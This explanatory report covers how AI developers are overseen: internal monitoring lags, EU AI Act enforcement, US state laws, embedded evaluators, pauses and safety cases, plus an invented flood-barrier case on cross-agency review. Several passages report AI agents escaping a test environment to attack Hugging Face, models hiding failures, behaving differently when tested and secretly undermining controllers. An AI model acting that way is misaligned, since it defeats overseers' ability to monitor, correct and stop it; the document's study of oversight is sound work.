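The vaccine laboratory, the bracket manufacturer and the health ministry could all build their agents on the same general-purpose model, an AI model that people can use for many kinds of task and adapt into specialised systems. None of the three can inspect how the developer trained the model. If training has taught it to hide its failures, all three agents could have the same fault. The developer also uses the model to write code and run research, often before anyone outside the company can try it, so oversight of the developer has to start inside the company.

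### Responsibilities inside the company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used three methods of hazard analysis from safety engineering to study a coding agent at an imaginary AI developer. The team, with members at the University of Oxford and the research organisation SaferAI, based the company on public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. They looked for ways its staff could lose control, meaning that they could no longer limit, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

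| Method | Question | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Do the published plans cover every duty? | Four duties have no named owner |
| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | How could a control fail to prevent harm? | An order to stop the agent could come too late |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | How could controls weaken through normal use? | Monitors and reviewers could gradually become less effective |

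The four duties are keeping the access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. Companies may have assigned these duties privately, but outsiders can't tell to whom. The public documents name someone who can put a model into temporary use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can withdraw it.

Monitoring also lags behind the work. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI uses a model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the review arrives about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take 180 actions in half an hour. Staff could still reverse a bad code change, but they could not take back a leaked password. When a company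 switches to a new model, the monitor may also keep looking for the old model's faults until someone updates it.

An agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A human reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers too. Hiding the explanation at first would help less once agents have also written most of the tests and documentation, because the reviewer would then be comparing the agent's code with the agent's earlier work.

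The paper does not show that these possible failures occur at any company. Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how developers say they operate, and used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. Other analysts might have found different ones. The paper's analysis of gradual decline assumes that the agent is not trying to evade its controls.

An auditor checking whether controls are weakening would need figures collected over time, such as how long staff take to respond to an alert, how many exceptions to the access rules have built up, and how many of the agent's changes each reviewer handles. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers publish summaries and give the full figures to a designated auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. As another internal control, a National Law Review article on AI systems that help build their successors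 suggests requiring documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build the next one.

### What the European Commission can compel

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to correct a problem, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

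The heaviest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk because they are very capable or have a large effect on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission says that developers of such models must notify it, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

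The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes how an inspection would work. The Commission may request a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and access to the computers that run it. Inspectors may get more access than the developer's own employees have, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors looked at. In an emergency, it can order interim measures on preliminary evidence of a violation, such as keeping a model off the market.

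The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous twelve months. This protects their independence, but it could count against the people who know the models best, since many have recently worked with the developers.

The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

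The AI Act's rules on human oversight are in a different part of the law. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

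Even then, the two articles would probably not cover the ministry's agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public health care and prioritising emergency patients, but not writing a memorandum on waiting times. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over the developer of the underlying model.

### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an OpenAI test. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

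Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. On this reading, the Act would cover the incidents, but a developer's duties would begin only after its precautions had failed.

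Another reading relies on Article 55. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this reading, developers would have to take precautions before an escape. The reading is easier to defend for a model that the company later releases than for one it never releases.

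The European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information in October and received their replies on 24 November. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the first enforcement test of the EU's AI Act. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

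### State laws in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law, so the main binding duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

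SB 53 clearly covers some internal use. A developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for this duty, among others.

The law's definition of an incident is narrower. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability, so the law might not have required a report.

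New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

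Illinois also regulates particular uses of AI. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and a 2025 law bars AI from providing therapy. These duties fall mainly on employers and therapy providers, who usually know no more than the ministry does about how a developer trained its model.

### Governments that test but cannot compel

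The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, test advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In 2024, under their earlier names, they jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators may not have. But developers give them early access by agreement, and neither institute can block a release.

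| Body | Can it compel a developer? | When does its role begin? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, through orders, inspections and fines | When a model reaches the EU market, and possibly earlier |
| California | Yes, through disclosure duties and penalties | During internal use for some duties, at release for others |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes, through disclosure duties and penalties | Largely as in California |
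| UK and US testing institutes | No | When the developer grants access, often before release |
| Private evaluators | No, beyond what their contracts allow | When the contract says so, which can be during training |

The distinction between release and internal use matters more as developers use their own models for more work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the models involved in the 2026 incidents were not yet public. A rule that applied only from release would have required nothing of their developers at the time.

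### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier. These tests also reveal little about a developer's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises it is being tested. Apollo evaluates AI models and stands to gain from wider access, but the timing of the incident supports its claim that pre-release tests could not have caught it.

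Developers have also controlled what evaluators could say. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's unedited reasoning and a version without safeguards. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public account. Such a report may be honest, but readers cannot know what an unapproved version would have contained.

METR had wider access in a pilot study earlier that year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. The study covered one month, so it could not show whether the controls weakened later.

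On 12 September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the technology it would evaluate.

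On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and a company could satisfy that wording while giving the auditor or evaluator much less access than Amodei and Altman had promised.

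### What the companies have done since

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what its evaluators know.

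NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information | None named |
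| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

METR can object publicly to a deletion without revealing what Anthropic removed, which is a clear improvement on an evaluation that needs the developer's approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's embedded team works separately, so colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its findings. But Anthropic chose its evaluator and decided what to withhold. The Commission can demand some of the same information by law, including a model's weights.

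CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees reluctant to speak to evaluators, who need candid answers. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it does not list private evaluators among the protected recipients of such reports.

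On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which provides for less access than Altman promised, and did not mention his promise. Mowshowitz accepts that this first phase could lead to fuller access.

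### How much assurance does an audit give?

The word "audit" can describe anything from a short test to years of inspection. To help readers tell these apart, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in 2026. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit that gives limited assurance. The highest, AAL-4, involves continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Bodkin and colleagues explain that from AAL-2 upwards, auditors spend at least several months examining a company's management, security and safety processes as well as its models. They can interview staff to learn how the processes work in practice.

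METR's position at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, provided it lasts long enough, while SecureBio's review is closer to AAL-1. Neither arrangement is designed to rule out deliberate deception by the company. The AAL scale also doesn't cover whether employees understand the work their AI systems produce, which Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits examine.

An auditor also needs specific claims to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or disprove each one and report the results publicly. A claim like "we monitor our agents carefully" is hard to disprove, but "our monitor covers every internal agent" is false if an evaluator finds one agent the monitor missed.

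### Pauses and safety cases

Evaluators can report a danger, but someone still has to decide whether to stop work. In its original safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version in force since 24 February 2026 omits that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic committed instead to publish plans for improving safety and reports on the risks.

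A reasonable argument for the change is that if one developer pauses and its rivals continue, the public may face almost the same danger while the most cautious company loses influence. But each company can use that argument to keep going, and the promise now lapses under close competition, when a developer is most tempted to skip precautions. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company's lead was "significant".

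OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that a pause can have less effect than it seems to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company paused some training for two weeks after discovering the July breach. In August, it imposed further restrictions on models in the class of GPT-6 Astra. Computing power for those models fell by about 59% the following week, but computing power for other models rose by about 17%, offsetting most of the reduction. The restrictions may still have reduced the risk from the most dangerous models, but they did not come close to slowing the company's research by 59%.

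In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before they continue training a frontier model, and to delay training if the argument fails. Conventional pre-release tests are used to judge whether a finished model is safe enough to sell. The safety case would have to justify the next stage of training, during which the model might already be able to attack other computers.

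Apollo's work suggests what such a case might contain. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about whether a model would secretly undermine the people who control it:

1. Training did not reward the model for undermining them.
2. Rigorous tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
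4. The company would notice if the model reasoned about doing so.

The third claim is especially hard to support because the company needs reliable records from every copy of the model. OpenAI could not have made the fourth claim about the agents behind the July breach, because it was not monitoring their reasoning.

A safety case for training would also need an independent judge, for the same reason the Nimrod's safety case did. The judge would need the authority to keep training on hold, which embedded evaluators do not have.

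### Voluntary or binding duties?

Voluntary agreements are quick. METR's staff were inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, whereas the EU took years to agree and apply its rules. Developers and evaluators can also change the terms as they learn which information is useful. A law written too early could require tests that soon become obsolete. The National Law Review article suggests that regulators avoid this by naming the outcomes they want to prevent, such as an AI system escaping its permitted environment, and letting each company show how its controls prevent them.

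A voluntary promise lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. Anthropic changed its pause commitment, and OpenAI's first agreements may give less than Altman promised. Neither company needed anyone's permission. Critics quoted by CNBC compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Anthropic also draws a comparison with banking, where supervisors place permanent examiners inside large banks. That comparison supports embedded evaluation, but bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour.

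Binding duties also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage if every developer must meet the same conditions before it continues training. This may explain why a company would ask for rules that restrict it, as OpenAI did in September when it called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Established companies may also benefit if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, so lawmakers have reason to limit the heaviest duties to the largest developers, as California does.

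A national law cannot bind every competitor, and enforcing it can cause a diplomatic dispute. Bloomberg reports that formal EU proceedings could increase tension with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A regulator with too few experts may also accept well-written documents without checking whether the controls work.

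Early agreements between developers and evaluators can show what access evaluators need, and a law can then guarantee that access at every large developer. Such a law would have to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". The law would also have to cover the internal use of models as well as their release, protect employees who speak to evaluators, and let evaluators publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

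## Who coordinates oversight when one system works in all three fields?

Research committees, engineers and elected officials are each responsible for work in their own field, and newer laws hold developers accountable for the underlying models. When one AI system produces a plan that spans science, engineering and policy, someone also has to check how the parts fit together.

In an invented example, a port city asks an AI agent how to protect a low-lying district from floods. The agent proposes a new plastic composite, a design for a river barrier made from it, and a change to the building rules. New homes in the district must currently have their ground floors half a metre above the street. The agent argues that the barrier would make this unnecessary, so homes could be cheaper and easier to enter in a wheelchair.

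The plan makes at least six claims, and a different body can check each one.

| Claim | Who can check it | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The composite panels are strong enough | A materials laboratory | Whether they stay stiff after decades in salty water |
| The barrier will keep out all but a 1-in-200-year flood | An independent structural engineer | Whether the laboratory's figures apply to this river |
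| The forecast of river levels is right | The flood agency | How many people will move in once the rules change |
| The barrier will not push water onto towns downstream | The environmental regulator | Changes to the design after the review |
| Homes without raised floors will be safe | The building standards office | Whether the barrier will last as long as the homes |
| The benefits justify the cost and the remaining risk | The city council | Whether the forecasts are right |

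The new building rule depends on the composite panels staying stiff in salt water, which nobody has tested. The laboratory soaked the panels in fresh water for 1,000 hours, and they did not break. But the river is tidal, and a panel that softens in salt water could bend and open a gap at its seals without breaking. The engineer took the panels' stiffness from the laboratory's report, and the building office assumed the barrier would work because an engineer had signed the design.

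With a working barrier, each home has a 1 in 200 chance of flooding in any year, and about a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 60 years. If the seals start to leak after 20 years and the annual chance rises to 1 in 20, the 60-year chance is about 88%.

Other claims also fall outside every body's remit. The engineer assumes that the city will replace the seals every 15 years, but the council's budget covers only construction. The flood agency chose the 1-in-200-year standard for the district's 4,000 residents, but the new building rule is meant to attract thousands more.

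These gaps also occur in projects run entirely by people, but an AI agent can make them harder to notice. A human engineer might phone the chemist and mention that the river is salty. When one agent writes every part, that conversation may not happen, and the matching figures and terms make the plan look coherent. The city could ask the agent to list everything each part relies on from the others. Someone else would have to check the list, because it would omit any assumption the agent had missed.

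### Four institutional designs

Governments could organise the oversight in at least four ways.

| Design | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators with a coordinating forum | Deep in each field, weak between fields | Quick to set up, slow to settle disputes | Public bodies, separate from the developer | Clear for each part, unclear for the whole |
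| Lead agency | Draws on the other agencies | One timetable, but the slowest agency can delay it | The lead may favour its own project | One agency answers for the review |
| Single AI regulator | Strong on AI, weaker on barriers and buildings | Needs a new law, then offers one point of contact | A public body, but one that companies can lobby | One body answers to the legislature |
| Licensed independent verification organisations | Can pay for scarce specialists | Can adapt quickly | Companies choose and pay their own checkers | Divided between government and private firms |

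A forum or a lead agency can review the flood plan. Supporters of a single AI regulator or licensed verifiers mainly want those bodies to examine the AI system that wrote the plan. The difference matters because a safe, well-tested model can still propose a bad flood barrier.

### Sector regulators with a forum

The simplest arrangement is for each body to keep its present powers and meet regularly with the others. In 2020, Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life concluded that existing regulators should adapt to the challenges of AI in their own sectors, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. This approach suits the flood plan well, because people who have inspected barriers for years know how they fail, whoever designed them.

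The main objection is that no one may be responsible for a given problem. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 UK regulators have remits relating to AI. The regulators for competition, data protection and communications founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. The forum has a joint work plan but no legal powers of its own.

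The forum has made some cooperation easier. In 2024 it launched a pilot service that gave companies joint answers to questions involving more than one of its members. In *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said that the forum had also worked on fairness in AI with the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which is not a member.

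Breeze couldn't immediately think of anything that none of the three regulated, but he described "edge cases", including AI chatbots and image generators, that did not fall squarely under the online safety law. A forum can identify such gaps, but Parliament has to close them. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving the DRCF a legal basis and the power to settle conflicts by directing its members, but it still has neither. No DRCF member regulates flood barriers, so the invented city would need a different forum.

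Regulators also need money to cooperate. Ofcom told the committee it had around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The Equality and Human Rights Commission said its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, and its chair wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly before doing anything else.

The United States has long divided oversight of biotechnology among several agencies. In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which used existing laws to assign responsibility for genetically engineered products, broadly by their use. The Food and Drug Administration covered food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency covered pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture covered plants that might be pests. If a product needed review by several agencies, the framework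 called for a lead agency and coordinated reviews.

This let companies bring products to market without waiting for a new law, and a 2017 update clarified which agency handled what. But oversight of some products failed. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a maize that makes its own insecticide, for animal feed but not for human food, because tests had not ruled out allergic reactions. The agency relied on farmers and grain dealers to keep StarLink apart from other maize. In September 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells, and food companies had to recall their products. Federal scientists later tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them. The EPA nevertheless decided to stop approving such crops for feed alone.

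A different gap appeared in 2011, when the Department of Agriculture decided that it had no authority over a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller. The department's authority came from a law on plant pests, and the developer had used no genetic material from a plant pest. The EPA regulated the weedkiller but not the grass. The composite barrier could also fall outside a regulator's authority if the law on construction materials covered only concrete and steel.

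### A lead agency

In US environmental reviews, a lead agency coordinates the others. In 2023, Congress wrote detailed rules for lead agencies into the National Environmental Policy Act. Agencies choose the lead by considering, among other things, which agency is most involved, which can approve the project and which has the expertise. If they fail to choose within 45 days of a request, an affected party can ask the White House Council on Environmental Quality to decide.

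The lead agency sets a timetable, brings in the other agencies and supervises a single document. The other agencies keep their legal powers, so a building office could still reject the agent's rule. For the flood plan, the main advantage is that one official would have to read the laboratory's report together with the building rule.

The process has been slow. The Council found that agencies took an average of 4.5 years to complete the 1,276 environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2018 that it examined. Coordination did not cause all of that delay, since projects also stall when they lack money or the developer changes them. The 2023 amendments set a two-year limit for a full statement, which the lead agency can extend.

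A lead agency may also define its task too narrowly. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a proposed 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah did not have to assess the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells at one end and refining at the other. By the same reasoning, an agency reviewing the flood barrier might leave out the homes built behind it later. The city would have to define the barrier and the building rule as one project from the start.

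The strongest objection to having the most involved agency lead is that it may not be independent, because it is often the one that wants to build the project. If the flood agency had campaigned for a barrier for ten years, its staff might be slow to pursue doubts about the panels. An outside reviewer with the right to publish a dissent would reduce this risk and let the agency keep the lead.

### A single AI regulator

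In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single independent AI body, established by law. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* argues that UK law applies to AI mainly when someone uses it, which places responsibility on users rather than designers. It adds that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks.

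Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee wants the new body to test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, order dangerous systems off the market and provide remedies in individual cases. Developers of powerful models would also have to submit new models to the AI Security Institute, which now tests models with developers' agreement.

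At the February hearing, committee member Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines. She said that both can do great good and serious damage, and that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Breeze replied that the answer depends on the comparison, and that if AI is more like electricity, governments would normally leave it to the regulators of each sector it affects.

Both comparisons fit part of the flood plan. If the agent habitually omits laboratory test conditions, that fault could affect work on barriers, bridges and medicines, and a single AI regulator would be well placed to find it and warn everyone. But the regulator would have no special ability to tell whether this composite softens in salt water.

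Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, make the same objection more generally, warning that a central body could lack specialist knowledge of each sector and apply one approach to all of them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, also told the committee that it did not consider the privacy problems of AI "insurmountable under the current legislation". The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed with no commitments.

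The committee's proposal and sector regulation are easier to combine than the debate suggests. Breeze said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate to it the questions within its expertise. In the invented city, an AI regulator could examine the agent while a lead agency reviewed the plan.

### Licensed independent verification organisations

Independent verification organisations are private bodies, licensed or recognised by government, that check whether AI developers meet set requirements. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the fullest case for giving such bodies regulatory power and proposes a four-step system. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which these regulators would oversee.

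1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each company must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one, and may switch.
4. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems. Governments struggle to turn general aims into technical tests for AI, and the industry bodies that write such tests do not answer to voters. The public also can't always read industry standards for free. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had published by summer 2022. They propose that elected governments choose the goals and private regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting them.

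One objection to private regulators is that companies will choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark answer that these regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on results, because a regulator that missed the government's target could lose its licence. This answer is persuasive when failures are frequent enough to measure, as with car accidents.

Judging private regulators by their results works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a regulator oversees 20 flood barriers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year. The government would expect one failure every 50 years. If the regulator's carelessness made failures five times as likely, the average wait for one would still be ten years. Hadfield and Clark address a similar problem in their biological weapons example by having a government expert group judge the regulators' methods. This is sensible, but the government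 would still need experts who understand the technology.

The way governments pay private regulators could also cause problems. *Both eyes open* (2023), which uses game theory to model this kind of market, warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adjust to how hard the regulators look. It recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward if they miss something they should have found. The model assumes a government powerful enough to make every AI company use a regulator.

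No such market for AI exists yet. Bodkin, Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that the few existing organisations mostly rely on voluntary access. There are also few leading AI companies, so a verifier that offends one customer may have trouble replacing it.

California took a first step on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), the law sets requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of the organisations that assess these risks. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. But the SB 813 framework is voluntary, so it lacks the central feature of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the duty to hire a licensed regulator.

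The Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, shows how private certification can fail when a decision involves a new material, a design and building rules at once. The cladding's manufacturer, Arconic, had test results showing that its panels burned much worse when folded into the box shape used on the tower than when fixed flat. The public inquiry's final report in 2024 found that Arconic had kept this from the British Board of Agrément, the private body that certified the panels. Designers and building inspectors could then rely on a certificate that omitted those results. The inquiry also criticised the certifier for depending too much on what manufacturers told it.

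The inquiry recommended a single regulator for construction. The government accepted this in principle but declined to let the regulator test and certify products, because it would then have to oversee its own certificates. A single regulator might have noticed that several bodies were relying on the same document, but it would still have needed a way to obtain the missing results.

### What must pass between the bodies?

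Whichever design a government chooses, the bodies have to exchange assumptions, evidence, incident reports and orders to stop. For the flood plan, a lead agency could keep a shared register with one entry for every result that another part of the plan uses. The entry for the panels' stiffness would give the figure, record that the laboratory tested the panels for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) in fresh water, and list the barrier design and the building rule as relying on it. The building office could then see that the test is weak evidence of how stiff the panels will be after 60 years in a tidal river.

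Even a simple assumption can be misunderstood when it passes between teams. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, a task force set up by the US Army Corps of Engineers found that some flood defences stood up to two feet lower than their designers intended. Engineers had confused the reference level for heights on land with local sea level. A register that recorded heights without their reference level would not have prevented the mistake.

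Other bodies need the evidence behind a result as well as the certificate. Arconic's unfavourable test results, for example, would have been useful to London's building inspectors. The register should therefore include failed tests, and the agent's logs should show whether it left out any it had seen. Confidentiality rules can prevent regulators from sharing this evidence. UK law, for instance, restricts what Ofcom may disclose about a business, so regulators need legal permission to share such material before an emergency.

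If a similar panel cracks in another city, the incident report has to reach the laboratory, the engineer and the building office. If the panel cracked because the agent misread a test report, the AI regulator and the model's developer also need to know, because the same model may be advising a hospital. Each incident report should name the affected register entries so that the people who rely on them can act.

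The power to stop work is the hardest power to share. The laboratory can withdraw its certificate, but this does not by itself stop a builder from laying a low floor behind the barrier. The city could make new permits under the relaxed rule pause automatically if anyone withdraws the stiffness result, and the lead agency would then have to justify restarting them. A pause would not help homes already built, because raising a finished house by half a metre is expensive. It would be safer to build the barrier first and relax the building rule only after the panels had passed long tests in salt water.

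### What crosses borders?

The city's river may flow through another country, its panels may come from a factory abroad, and its agent may run on a foreign company's model. Governments already have binding rules for some of these cross-border links. Under the EU's 2007 Floods Directive, a member state may not adopt a measure that significantly increases flood risk in another country on the same river, unless the two have agreed on a solution. This duty applies whether or not an AI system contributed to the plan.

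International arrangements for the AI model are much weaker. Governments have met at a series of AI summits since 2023, and several have linked their testing institutes in a network that runs joint exercises. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy legally binds countries that ratify it, but the UK had signed and not ratified it by September 2026. British regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they did not expect the convention to give them new powers. Governments can share evidence and warnings through these channels, but cannot use any of them to halt a model or a barrier.

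Executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence to the committee in February 2026, and Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies would welcome greater harmonisation of standards. But agreement may take a long time. Hadfield and Clark point to an effort to harmonise medical device rules that began in 1992 and had not produced a common system after 20 years, largely because countries could not coordinate changes to their laws.

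One proposal is for countries to license the same private regulators while keeping different goals. A company could then reach several markets through one regulator, and a poorer country could benefit from checks that a richer one had already demanded. This would suit tests of a model's general behaviour, such as whether it reports its sources accurately. It would be less suitable for testing the port city's barrier, because a country with freshwater rivers could reasonably license a laboratory that doesn't test the effects of salt.
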